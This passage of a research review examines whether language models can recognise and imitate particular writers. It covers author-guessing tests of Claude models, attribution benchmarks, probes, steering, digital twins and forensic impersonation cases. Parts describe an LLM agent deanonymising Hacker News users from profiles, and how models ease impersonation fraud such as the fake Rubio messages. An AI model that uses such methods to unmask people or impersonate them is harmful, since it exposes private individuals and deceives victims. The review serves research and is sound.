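One possible explanation is that training suppressed the ability. A model that learns not to assert things it is unsure of may also learn not to guess authors, and a developer might discourage such guesses to protect people's privacy. This explains the refusals well. It explains the wrong answers less well, because a model that was merely reluctant should give the right name once somebody persuades it to answer. (How post-training could hide what a model still represents is a question for the next section.)

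The ability may instead have weakened. One user pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 on some unrelated benchmarks. Its one success with 500 words shows that it had not lost the ability completely.

The comparison may also be unfair to Opus 4.8. People had chosen their prompts because they worked with Opus 4.7, so a new model could easily do worse on them by chance. Results can also vary widely with the same model, as when Stevens's success rate fell from about 90% to 15% in a day. The refusals are probably a real change, since several people noticed them. But a handful of users with a few texts each is too little evidence to tell whether Opus 4.8 had less information about authors or only expressed less of it.

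Reports on Claude Fable 5, a larger model that Anthropic released in June 2026, describe how much it remembers about named people. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists one of them under "Fable Truesight". People gave the model a name and asked what it knew about that person. With no sign of a web search, it gave one blogger the exact titles of 24 posts. In some cases its written reasoning contained correct facts about a person but its final answer was a refusal, so the final answer can understate what a model has learned. Remembering facts about a person is a slightly different ability from recognising their prose, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

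### What a controlled test would add

*Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, that would address several of these problems, but it was only a plan at the time of the post. Its three main tasks would be inferring facts about an author, such as native language or profession; choosing the author from a list of candidates; and repeating both tasks after the text has been edited to remove easy clues.

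Those changes would include masking names and places, standardising punctuation, shuffling sentences and having a model paraphrase the text. If masking names reduced accuracy to chance, the model had been relying on names rather than style. If accuracy stayed above chance after masking but not after paraphrasing, the exact wording probably mattered.

The benchmark would also test the model separately on two groups of authors: bloggers and other public writers whose texts may be in the training data, and people recruited to write new texts. A large difference in results between the groups would suggest that the model depends on having seen an author before. The benchmark would compare the model's results with random guessing, conventional stylometry and human judges.

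To deal with refusals, the researchers would make models choose from fixed options. Where possible, they would read the probability the model assigns to each option instead of asking it for an answer. This would be a good way to compare Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, because a model can assign a high probability to the right name even if it would normally decline to say it.

However, TruesightBench by design doesn't test whether a model can name an author without a list of candidates, which is what made Piper's tests striking. Choosing among 20 people is much easier, as Järviniemi's results show. A high score would show that a model can detect differences in style, but not that it could identify an author without such a list.

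*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024), an older benchmark, shows how much such controls can matter. It tested whether models could tell if two texts had the same author. In the hardest version, which used articles from *The Guardian*, pairs by the same author covered different topics and pairs by different authors covered the same topic, so a model that relied on topic would go wrong. GPT-4 Turbo found about half of the same-author pairs. When half of all the pairs had the same author, 74% of its same-author judgements were correct, but this fell to 46% when only a quarter of the pairs had the same author. Baichuan2 judged nearly every pair to have the same author. GPT-4 Turbo's same-author judgements were much more reliable on the benchmark's other collections, which lacked this control. These models are now very old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the effect of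 the control is still relevant.

### Comparing authors with a model's own probabilities

A model can also identify an author by continuing a text, without being asked a question. One of dynomight's readers pasted the same unpublished post into Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from 2024, and added "Author:" at the end. The model continued with "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The blog had a subscription form with this spelling years earlier, so the model was probably reproducing text that used to appear below the blog's posts.

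An old base model therefore did better than eight of the ten newer chat models. This is weak evidence that base models are generally better at recognising authors, because the test used only one text and a few attempts, and the base model had a different prompt. A friend of dynomight's who had tried to imitate the blog with various models also reported that using this same base model mattered more than anything else.

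Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, turn this idea into a systematic method. To compare two texts, a chat model first rewrites each of them in a neutral style. A base model then receives the neutral and original versions of the first text as an example, followed by the neutral version of the second text. The program measures how well the base model predicts the original second text:

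score(t₂ | t₁) = average of log P(next token of t₂ | example from t₁, neutral version of t₂, earlier tokens of t₂)

The neutral version shows the model what the second text is about, so the example should help mainly by showing how its author writes. Suppose the second text contains "I reckon" where the neutral version has "I think". If the example also contains "I reckon", the model might give "reckon" a probability of 0.08, compared with 0.01 after an example by someone else (these numbers are invented). The word's score is then higher with the first example by ln 8, or about 2.1.

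To choose among candidate authors, the program uses each candidate's texts as examples and picks the candidate with the highest average score. Verification is harder because some texts are easier to predict than others, whoever wrote the example. The program therefore subtracts a baseline. The baseline can be the score without an example or a score based on examples by other people, which Miralles-González and colleagues call anchors. The program then swaps the roles of the two texts, repeats the comparison and averages the results.

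The method chose the right author more often than neural networks trained to recognise authors. With Llama 8B, a small model, it was right 70% of the time on one collection of fan fiction and 89% on another. STAR, the best of the trained networks, scored 63% and 76%. On corporate emails, the method was right only 21% to 24% of the time, still slightly more often than the trained networks, although some of them ranked the true author a little higher on average.

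The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for verification. The first column gives the average score across eleven sets of texts. The other two give scores on Reddit collections in which topic was little help.

| Method | Average | Reddit 2023 | Reddit 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from a 24B model, with anchors | 74.9 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Probabilities from the same model, no anchors | 70.3 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
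| STAR | 70.2 | 59.8 | 58.0 |
| LUAR (the better of two versions) | 70.0 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| StyleEmbedding, trained to ignore topic | 66.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Asking a 24B model, with the better of two prompts | 57.3 | 54.2 | 53.6 |

Larger models did better. With anchors, the average score rose from 67.4 for a 1-billion-parameter model to 74.9 for a 24-billion-parameter one. The trained networks still scored higher on some collections where topic was a useful clue. The anchors came from the same collections as the test texts, which wouldn't be possible in most real cases. Without anchors, the models' average advantage over STAR and LUAR almost disappeared.

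The most relevant result for imitation is that Miralles-González and colleagues did much worse when they asked a model directly about authorship than when they used the probabilities from a model of the same size. Part of the gap may exist because they used 2,000 labelled pairs to set the cutoff for the probability method but not for the prompts. Still, the result supports the idea that a model can contain information about style that doesn't show up in its answers.

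The same probabilities determine what a model writes, so a sample that makes an author's real wording more probable should also make the model more likely to produce similar wording. But the test is much easier than imitation. At each step, the model is given the author's actual words up to that point, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. To imitate the author, it would also have to maintain the style for hundreds of words and choose the content.

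### Finding people by what they say

Models can also identify people from facts in their posts, without recognising their style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts in a profile covering their career, interests and background. The researchers removed names, usernames and links, then gave the profile to a model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

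The agent received a description of the person instead of the person's own posts, so it had almost no access to their function words, punctuation or sentence rhythm. It succeeded by combining facts, much as a human investigator would. Lermen and colleagues contrast this with authorship attribution, which tries to remove the effect of subject matter. Their success rate probably greatly overestimates how often the agent would identify people who are trying to stay anonymous, since the users in the test had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. In a harder test on interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted, the agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists.

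A separate experiment on Reddit shows that users are easier to match when more information about them is available. The researchers split each user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them again, using only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had a single film in common, compared with 48.1% of those with ten or more.

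As with the guesses about Piper, the reliability of an answer depends on how many of the texts come from people the model could know. Lermen and colleagues write this as

precision = πR / [πR + πM + (1 − π)F]

where π is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. R is the share of those owners that the method names correctly, and M is the share for whom it names someone else. F is how often it names somebody when the true owner isn't among the candidates at all. Take R = 0.6, M = 0.05 and F = 0.05 (invented numbers). If every owner is among the candidates, precision is 92%. If only one in a hundred is, it falls to 11%.

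A careful attacker can avoid this by answering only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

The informal tests of Opus 4.7 mixed style with this kind of information. jefftk's passages mentioned a child's diet, a large family gathering and a dance organisation, all of which could point to a particular blogger. McArdle removed only some of the details from her eulogy. A test could separate the two by giving the model a plain summary of each passage instead of the passage itself. If the model still named the author, the facts alone would be enough to identify them, and the result would not be evidence that the model knew how that person writes.

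## What imitation reveals about a model's internal picture of a person

A model that imitates someone's writing might be using an internal picture of that person, including what they believe and want, or it might just be reproducing some of their habits. The two can look the same in a short email, but a model with an accurate picture of someone should be able to predict choices the person never wrote about.

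### Why predicting text may require inferring the writer

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can learn about writers from text alone. While predicting a text, the model sometimes forms a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, called an agent model, which then influences what the model writes next. In the paper's example, a writer claims that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence for it. Working out what else someone with this belief would think is more useful for predicting the next sentence than knowing what people usually write about vegetables.

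Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors another, and O-type authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles was a list of statements its author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles without telling it who wrote them. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time.

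So a network trained on an encyclopedia full of contradictions can still write like one consistent author. But all A-type authors in this example believe the same things, so the network only had to infer the type of author, not a particular person. Real models may also gain little from identifying the person. Once a model has inferred that a writer is an impatient camera reviewer, identifying which one probably improves its predictions only slightly, unless that person's writing is common in the training data.

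Andreas also cites evidence from models trained on real text. One network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing their star ratings. A single number inside it indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that number at an extreme value made the network write positive or negative reviews. In another experiment, researchers asked models questions whose most common answer online is wrong. The models answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Andreas describes such findings as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks", which seems right, since an intention to praise a product is a very small part of what there is to know about a person.

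Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the same idea as a mixture of possible speakers. In simplified form:

P(next message | conversation) = sum over speakers of P(next message | speaker, conversation) × P(speaker | conversation)

For example, suppose the conversation so far suggests a 0.8 probability that a customer is impatient and a 0.2 probability that they are patient. An impatient customer would ask for a refund next with probability 0.5, and a patient one with probability 0.1 (all numbers are invented). The model should then give a refund request a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. To imitate a particular person, the model would need enough context to put most of the probability on speakers very much like them.

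Kang and colleagues argue that post-training weakens this mechanism because it teaches the model to keep the same personality in every conversation. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human messages about as well as their own output, while the post-trained models predicted their own output very well and human messages much less well. This fits the theory but is only indirect evidence about individuals, since a model could produce the whole range of human messages and still attribute the wrong ones to a given speaker.

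### Role play without a fixed character

A model can also play a character without settling on who the character is. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot that keeps no hidden notes never picks one and only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the answers.

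Shanahan and colleagues similarly suggest that, at any point in a conversation, the model has a range of characters that fit everything so far, and each new sentence narrows the range. They take no position on whether a model contains explicit representations of these characters, so their account is compatible with that of Andreas, who also notes that a model doesn't start out committed to any particular beliefs.

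A model imitating a real customer from three of her reviews might say she would move abroad for a job the first time it is asked, and say she wouldn't the second time. Both answers are consistent with the reviews, but at least one is wrong about her. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about short descriptions. A few traits fit a huge number of people, so two runs with the same description may invent conflicting details without either being a mistake. They recommend adding each new detail to the prompt, or starting with a long life story.

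Regenerating an answer is thus an easy way to find out where a model has no settled picture of someone. Consistent answers don't show that it has one, because a post-trained model may give the same generic answer every time.

### Copying a style without the writer's aims

One objection to the agent-model argument is that a model can predict a person's writing habits without knowing their aims. It can learn that someone uses emojis and short sentences by counting how often they appear. Andreas quotes an example of what is missing when a model has learned only what text looks like. Continuing a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, GPT-3 wrote that the mother had always made it for them when they were a child. The sentences are fluent, but an author with coherent beliefs would not have written them.

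Newer models rarely make this kind of mistake, but they can still misstate someone's opinion while copying their manner well. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 216,000 public responses by 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews and replies to political blogs. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a small model, to reproduce each response, given a profile of the user and whatever they were responding to. The fine-tuned model copied users' tone well, but its responses were too long and often expressed the opposite opinion. A language model scored how well the main points of each generated response matched those of the real one, on a scale up to 100. The fine-tuned model averaged 6.5, compared with 9.5 for the same model without fine-tuning.

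Wu and colleagues then changed the training so that the model wrote down a user's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating, and was rewarded when these were consistent with the real response. This raised the score to 13.2. In a separate test, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. They rated this model's response closest to theirs 41% of the time, against 31% and 28% for the other two.

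This is good evidence that a model can learn someone's wording without learning their views. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on one person, because these models learned from many users at once and may have picked up how commenters write in general. Even the best score is very low, and a written list of beliefs doesn't show what the model represents internally.

The messaging experiment by Guo and colleagues, which did involve fine-tuning on one person, gave similar evidence. When asked whether they preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big ones. With fine-tuning alone, the model's reply was that the question was tough and both had their appeal, and it ended by returning the question. When the model could also look up old messages, its reply was that small cities were too slow for it.

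### Surface habits, types and individuals

It is easier to test whether a model has a picture of someone if we separate three possibilities. The model might represent only the person's surface habits, such as punctuation and favourite phrases. It might represent a type or community, such as American economics bloggers. Or it might represent an individual, with beliefs and goals that distinguish them from similar people. It could also represent some of each.

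| What the model holds | Style | Recognition | Held-out decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface habits | Matches the person on new topics | Works if the candidates have different habits | No better than for people in general |
| A type or community | Matches what the group has in common | Finds the right circle but often the wrong member | No better than for other members of the group |
| An individual | Matches, including when the situation changes | Separates the person from similar people | Better than for similar people, even on unfamiliar questions |

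There is fairly strong evidence that models pick up a person's surface habits, though the copies are often inaccurate. Fine-tuned models can imitate novelists convincingly, but the prompted model in Sawant's experiment gave each blogger a distinct style that poorly matched the blogger's own. Some apparent successes also depend on copied sentences.

Types explain many recognition mistakes, such as naming a better-known writer from the same circle. There is also some evidence from inside a model. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on requests written in styles that people associate with men or women and signed with a male or female name. A classifier using the model's internal state detected the style almost perfectly (0.988, where guessing scores about 0.5) but the gender of the name much less well (0.717). The style also changed the model's answers, while the name had no effect.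 So the model responded more to how a type of person writes than to being told who was writing. That could make it sensitive to someone's manner while missing facts about them.

The evidence for individuals is much weaker. Opus 4.7 recognized a few public writers, so it had learned something about each of them, but this could be a set of habits linked to a name. Decisions are a better test. Digital twins do well on questions close to those in their prompts, but their answers on new subjects correlate only weakly with the real people's. Models that had worked out a person's general outlook from the record should have done better on new subjects.

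Such failures don't prove that a model can't represent individuals, because a person's samples may not contain the necessary information. Nobody could tell from three camera reviews whether the reviewer would move abroad, for example. But missing information doesn't fully explain the twins' failures, since Ahn and colleagues' regression predicted people's answers better from the same records. Current models most likely represent types of people well, copy surface habits with varying success, and pick up separate facts about individuals without combining them into a general understanding of the person.

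### How probes and steering work

Researchers can also look for a picture of the writer inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal states, or activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property of the text from them. For a state h, a common type of probe calculates

P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

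where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. If the probe works on new texts, the states contain information about the property. This doesn't mean that the model uses the information. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe could partly detect the gender of the name, although the name had no effect on the answers.

Steering tests whether changing the states changes the output. The researcher takes a text y+ that has some property, such as a sarcastic tone, and a text y− that has the same content without it. The steering direction is the difference between their average states at one layer:

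s = h(y+) − h(y−)

While the model writes something new, the program adds this direction to its states:

h′ = h + αs

The number α sets how strongly s is applied, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. If the average states were (2, 5) for the sarcastic text and (1, 5) for the plain one, s would be (1, 0). With α = 0.5, a state of (3, 4) would become (3.5, 4). Real states have thousands of numbers instead of two.

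Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used a related method to find literary techniques inside Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's states down into many separate features. In each model, strengthening one feature made the prose show emotions through gestures and images instead of naming them. They also found features for eleven kinds of first-person voice, and some emotions appeared only when they combined several features. None of these features belonged to a particular author, so a model could produce a convincing imitation by mixing general-purpose techniques.

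### Steering towards one author's style

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) applied steering to individual authors. They had a model rewrite a sample of an author's writing so that one aspect of the style became its opposite, such as figurative language becoming literal. The aspects included tone, perspective, structure, syntax and vocabulary. They derived a steering direction from each aspect and combined several into a direction for the author. They then used the combined direction to make Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B rewrite other people's texts in the author's style.

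Across 15 authors, the directions for different aspects of one author's style all pointed broadly the same way. After the researchers removed this shared part, the leftovers were still large, at 63% of the original directions' length on average, and 60% of pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. As a simple illustration, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) are similar overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing their shared part, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Averaging the two original directions would cancel these leftovers out.

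Some of this conflict arises because the leftovers roughly add up to zero once the shared part is removed, so some pairs have to point in opposing directions even if the aspects have no real tension between them. Changing the leftovers gives better evidence that they matter. With only the shared part, the rewritten texts scored 0.267 on a measure of similarity to the author's style. Adding the leftovers raised the score to 0.339, and reversing them lowered it to 0.153. The leftovers alone gave a negative score, so they helped only in combination with the shared part.

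Tran and colleagues call the shared part an "authorship backbone", but a language model wrote the contrasting versions. They acknowledge that the shared part could partly reflect how that model rewrites text rather than how the author writes. The model also had trouble changing one aspect at a time. When asked to change vocabulary, it changed vocabulary the most in 98.5% of cases, but when asked to change structure, it changed structure the most in only 25.5%. The directions could therefore be similar partly because the rewrites were similar.

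The method improved style only modestly. On Reddit posts with Qwen3 4B, the steered texts had a LUAR similarity of 0.665 to the target author's sample, compared with 0.660 for steering with a single direction and 0.653 for a prompt that described the same aspects in words. The differences were larger on some other measures. The main results don't include similarity scores for two samples by the same author or by different authors, so they don't show how close 0.665 is to the similarity between an author's own texts.

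Even a direction that reproduced someone's style perfectly wouldn't show that the model represents that person. The experiment aimed to change how a text sounds while preserving what it says, so the author's opinions played no part in it. A direction that makes text blunt, concrete and informal would also suit thousands of other people who write that way. In Andreas's toy network, by contrast, the authors differed only in what they believed, and steering the network changed the beliefs it expressed. The equivalent for a real person would be a direction, calculated from their writing on one subject, that made the model predict their decisions on another.

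### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may also contain information that its answers don't show. Miralles-González and colleagues found that a model's probabilities were a better guide to which person wrote a text than the model's direct answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined why such gaps occur when models judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The study used six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. Its methods could also be used to study personal authorship.

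The texts were chat messages by students, segments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, along with AI versions of each. Laubrock trained probes to separate the two kinds of text, then asked the models directly. To capture weak preferences, the study used the probability each model gave to the answers "AI" and "human" instead of its final answer. It measured how well these preferences separated the texts using sensitivity:

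d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model did no better than guessing. A negative value means it rated AI texts as less AI-like than human texts.

| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Base models' answers, d′ | Post-trained models' answers, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
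| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes worked well on all three kinds of text, with results equivalent to AUCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and above 0.99. The models' answers were mostly close to guessing or worse. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of these answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), roughly the difference between an AUC of 0.60 and guessing. Average sensitivity fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two of them, and it rose in 4 of the 18 individual comparisons.

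To find out what had changed, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. From the middle layers onwards, copying the states for the question that followed the text transferred the change, but copying the states for the text did not. So in those layers, post-training had mainly altered how the model used its information about the text to produce an answer.

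Most post-trained models erred in the same way, treating long words, nouns and adjectives in the chat messages as signs of AI when they were more typical of the humans. Labelled examples helped, but didn't remove the gap between the base and post-trained models. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training, it got better at judging the newspaper segments and textbook summaries but tended to mistake humans for AI, and AI for humans, in the chats. A probe trained on the newspaper segments also tended to get the chats backwards, so the signs of AI writing in one genre can be signs of human writing in another.

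Post-training sometimes improves answers. Laubrock also tested negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers.

Laubrock's results make it more plausible that training could spoil a model's answers while leaving the information behind them intact. That could explain why Claude Opus 4.8 seemed worse than Opus 4.7 at naming authors, but the results don't show that this happened to Opus 4.8, which is a much larger model and was doing a different task.

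A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes on the chat messages, with a d′ of 1.73, and was almost perfect on the other texts. A probe can therefore succeed using ordinary differences in vocabulary, and one trained to distinguish two people's texts might work just as well even if the model had no picture of either person. To establish that the model has such a picture, researchers would need to show that the probe beats word counts, that it still works when both people change subject or genre, and that the information it detects affects what the model predicts about them.

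### Scoring style and decisions for the same people

The test that would settle most would score style and held-out decisions for the same people. Researchers could recruit people in pairs who belong to the same community and have similar backgrounds and writing habits. A model would receive one person's writing, write something new as that person, and predict decisions that the writing doesn't mention. The researchers would then compare the results with the records of both members of the pair:

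individual gain = match with the person's own record − match with the other person's record

If a model has learned only a person's surface habits, it should match that person's style slightly better than the style of a second person of the same type, but it should match the first person's decisions no better than the second's. If it has learned only the type, it should match the two people about equally well on both style and decisions. If it has learned the individual, it should match the first person better on both. A model that correctly predicted 64% of the first person's decisions would give almost no evidence of having captured that individual if the same predictions matched 63% of the second person's.

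A second version of the input could replace the person's writing samples with neutral paraphrases that keep their opinions but remove most of their style. If the model still predicted the person's decisions just as well, it was relying on what they said. If its predictions got worse, something in the style had helped predict the person's choices.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides imitation into six abilities. Three concern what a person says (consistent opinions, memory and reasoning), and three how they say it (word choice, tone and sentence structure). The benchmark uses posts by Chinese social media users, Telegram messages and the speech of characters in novels. In the main task, a model reads someone's history and picks their real reply from four options.

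| Part of the benchmark | Source of the wrong options | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Other users' real replies | 53.9% | 46.9% |
| Telegram | Described both as real messages and as written by GPT-5 | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Novels | Written by language models | 90.2% | 89.4% |

The models did far better on questions where a machine probably wrote at least some of the wrong options. There, they may have picked the human-written reply without recognising whose it was, so the social media score is the most informative. On 50 of the social media questions, three human experts averaged 64% and GPT-5 scored 60%. The models were also worse at writing a reply than at choosing one. To test their writing, GPT-5 was given a model's reply alongside the three wrong options and picked the one closest to the person. Even for the best models, it picked the model's reply less than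 half the time.

On average, the models did best on word choice and consistent opinions and worst on tone and memory, so they did not simply copy style well and miss opinions. But the paper is inconsistent about which abilities are weakest, since the abstract includes sentence structure and the conclusion includes stable opinions. More importantly, each social media or Telegram user contributes only one question. High scores for style and opinions can therefore come from different people, and the results don't show whether a model that writes like someone also reproduces that person's views. The results also measure how well models choose replies, which is different from making decisions.

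The benchmark by Wu and colleagues solves part of this problem because it has many responses per person and separate scores for beliefs, goals, values and stance. It doesn't measure whether the simulated responses would pass as the person's own writing, and its scores depend on a language model's reading of one real response. Its book reviews would be a good place to start because they come from 209 customers with an average of 192 reviews each, enough to calculate a same-author ceiling on LUAR for every customer. The star ratings on Amazon reviews would be simple decisions to predict, with each book's average rating as a baseline.

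Park and colleagues' interviews allow a harder test with existing data, because the twins built from them predicted people's survey answers well but not their choices in economic games. Nobody seems to have checked whether the twins also speak like the people they represent. If the twins that spoke most like those people predicted their choices no better than the other twins did, that would be strong evidence that a model can learn how someone speaks without learning how they decide.

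## Impersonation, deception and the limits placed on imitation

Criminals impersonated people in writing long before language models existed. Some kept it up for months or years, though their imitations failed once a linguist examined them.

### Murderers who wrote as their victims

Jenny Nicholl disappeared in the north of England on 30 June 2005, but someone kept sending texts from her phone. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared these messages with texts that she and her former lover, David Hodgson, had certainly written. Grant's *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers* describes one of the differences. When Nicholl used a digit in place of a word, she put a space after it, as in "ave 2 go". The suspect messages had no space, as in "go2shop", and neither did Hodgson's. A court convicted him of her murder in February 2008.

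Coulthard's conclusion was narrower than the verdict. Grant reports in *Text messaging forensics* that Coulthard found Nicholl unlikely to have sent the last messages and Hodgson to be one of a small group of possible authors. Very few of the many people who must have written "go2shop" in 2005 could have had Nicholl's phone. Coulthard had given similar evidence about Danielle Jones, who disappeared in 2001. Within hours, her phone had sent two messages that she probably didn't write, and a court later convicted her uncle of murdering her.

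Jamie Starbuck imitated his wife, Debbie, for much longer. He killed her in April 2010, left England within a month and spent 31 months travelling through 32 countries, writing to her family from her email account as if she were with him. The NZ Herald reports that he also spent almost £65,000 of her money. He admitted the murder and got a 30-year sentence in May 2013, according to LCCSA's *Killer* (2013).

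*Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Roemling and Grieve, 2024) describes how Jamie overused semicolons in emails to sound like Debbie. The semicolons were hard to interpret at first, because Jamie normally used few and the disputed emails had far more than even Debbie's, so the count alone matched neither of them. The grammar of the emails pointed to Jamie.

An analyst who already suspects the husband may find his writing habits in every text. In *The Starbuck Case* (2022), Grant and Grieve, the two linguists who worked on the case, explain how they tried to prevent this. Grieve carried out the analysis with restricted access to the texts, and Grant wrote the report for the court. They think such precautions reduce the risk of bias but may never remove it.

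Debbie's family, who had known her all her life, believed the emails. Her sister later said that for nearly three years they had lived "with the illusion that she was alive and happy". Apart from the style of the emails, the evidence against Starbuck was that Debbie's passport had expired, money had moved from her account to his, and his laptop contained a confession.

### What a language model changes

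Language models help impersonators mainly by saving them work. Zeng and Nini point out that earlier programs for changing a text's style often relied on hand-written rules, took a lot of time and tended to damage the text's fluency or meaning. Elaborate prompts add little, so a beginner with a chatbot can do almost as well as a skilled user.

The speed with which language models can imitate people matters more for fraud than for murder. Starbuck had years to practise imitating one person, but a fraudster who breaks into a company's email system could use a model to imitate every employee that same afternoon. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2023 warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals might use language models for phishing and fraud in the style of particular people.

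But a model can't provide access to the victim's phone or account. Hodgson needed Nicholl's handset, and Starbuck knew Debbie's passwords because he had set up an online account for her. It also can't supply private facts that its user doesn't have. If a mother asks her daughter's impersonator how the dentist went, imitating the daughter's punctuation won't provide the answer. A stolen mailbox is useful to an impersonator because it contains writing samples and many of the facts, as well as giving access to the account.

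A model could also make it harder to find the culprit. In both murder cases, the suspect's own habits showed through the imitation, so the linguists could compare the suspect's writing with the victim's. If Starbuck had used a chatbot, they might still have shown that Debbie didn't write the emails, but many of the remaining habits would have been those of a chatbot used by millions of people. Gupta and Ishihara's classifier usually identified which model had written a review, but that kind of result wouldn't have shown the police that the husband had used the chatbot. Saved chats on the suspect's computer might then be better evidence than anything in the emails.

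### Why failing a forensic test does not make an imitation harmless

Most prompted imitations fail authorship verification, but a verification program has plenty of genuine writing to compare them with. A victim of impersonation may have only a two-line message that appears to come from an expected sender and asks them to act within the hour. Starbuck's emails deceived people for more than two and a half years before they failed a careful comparison with Debbie's.

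Verification programs also need more text than a scam usually contains. *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* cites research suggesting that standard methods perform poorly on texts of fewer than 500 words. Criminal texts examined by Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words, and most had fewer than 200. A fraudulent text message might have 20 words. An analyst can pool many messages from one impersonator, as in the Starbuck case, but a fraudster who needs only one reply may never send that many.

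An authorship test also helps only if someone asks for it. Grant surveyed all 186 phones that police in Northamptonshire, England, seized over three months. The phones held about 10,000 text messages. The case files for twelve of them mentioned a suspicion that the owner hadn't sent every message, but the police didn't consult a linguist about any of the twelve. Even a message that passes a test could be an imitation, because deliberate attacks on verification programs have been better at fooling them than plain prompting.

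There is little research on whether people accept a message that imitates someone they know. The closest studies concern public figures. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2024 study in which Steffen Herbold and colleagues had a language model answer questions from a British political debate programme while impersonating the real participants. Members of the British public judged the model's answers more authentic and more relevant than the participants' actual answers.

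This shows that invented statements attributed to public figures can be believable, not that the model imitated the individual speakers accurately. An answer given live on television often reads badly on the page. Most viewers also have only a vague idea of how a particular politician talks, so participants may have been judging whether an answer sounded like a politician in general. The friends in Guo and colleagues' messaging experiment were harder to fool, but they saw the real and simulated replies side by side and knew that some were imitations. A friend who received a single message with no warning would probably be worse at spotting an imitation.

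### Style, cloned voices and false accounts

In the best-known recent case, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in June 2025 with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and posed as the US Secretary of State. According to a State Department cable that the *Washington Post* reported the following month, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and invited another by text to talk on Signal. The cable described the messages as AI-generated imitations of both Rubio's voice and his writing style.

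Officials said the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Without the messages, we can't tell how closely they resembled Rubio's writing, and an invitation to move to Signal shows little of a writer's style. The false account name and the voice probably did more to make the approach believable, since few of the recipients would have known how Rubio writes a text message.

A similar case involved Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that senators, governors and business executives had received messages and calls from someone claiming to be her, and that some heard a voice like hers. A few grew suspicious because the caller asked questions about President Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer. Some of the texts also had broken grammar or were more formal than hers. A poor imitation of someone's style can therefore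 expose an impersonator, at least to people who know the real person's messages.

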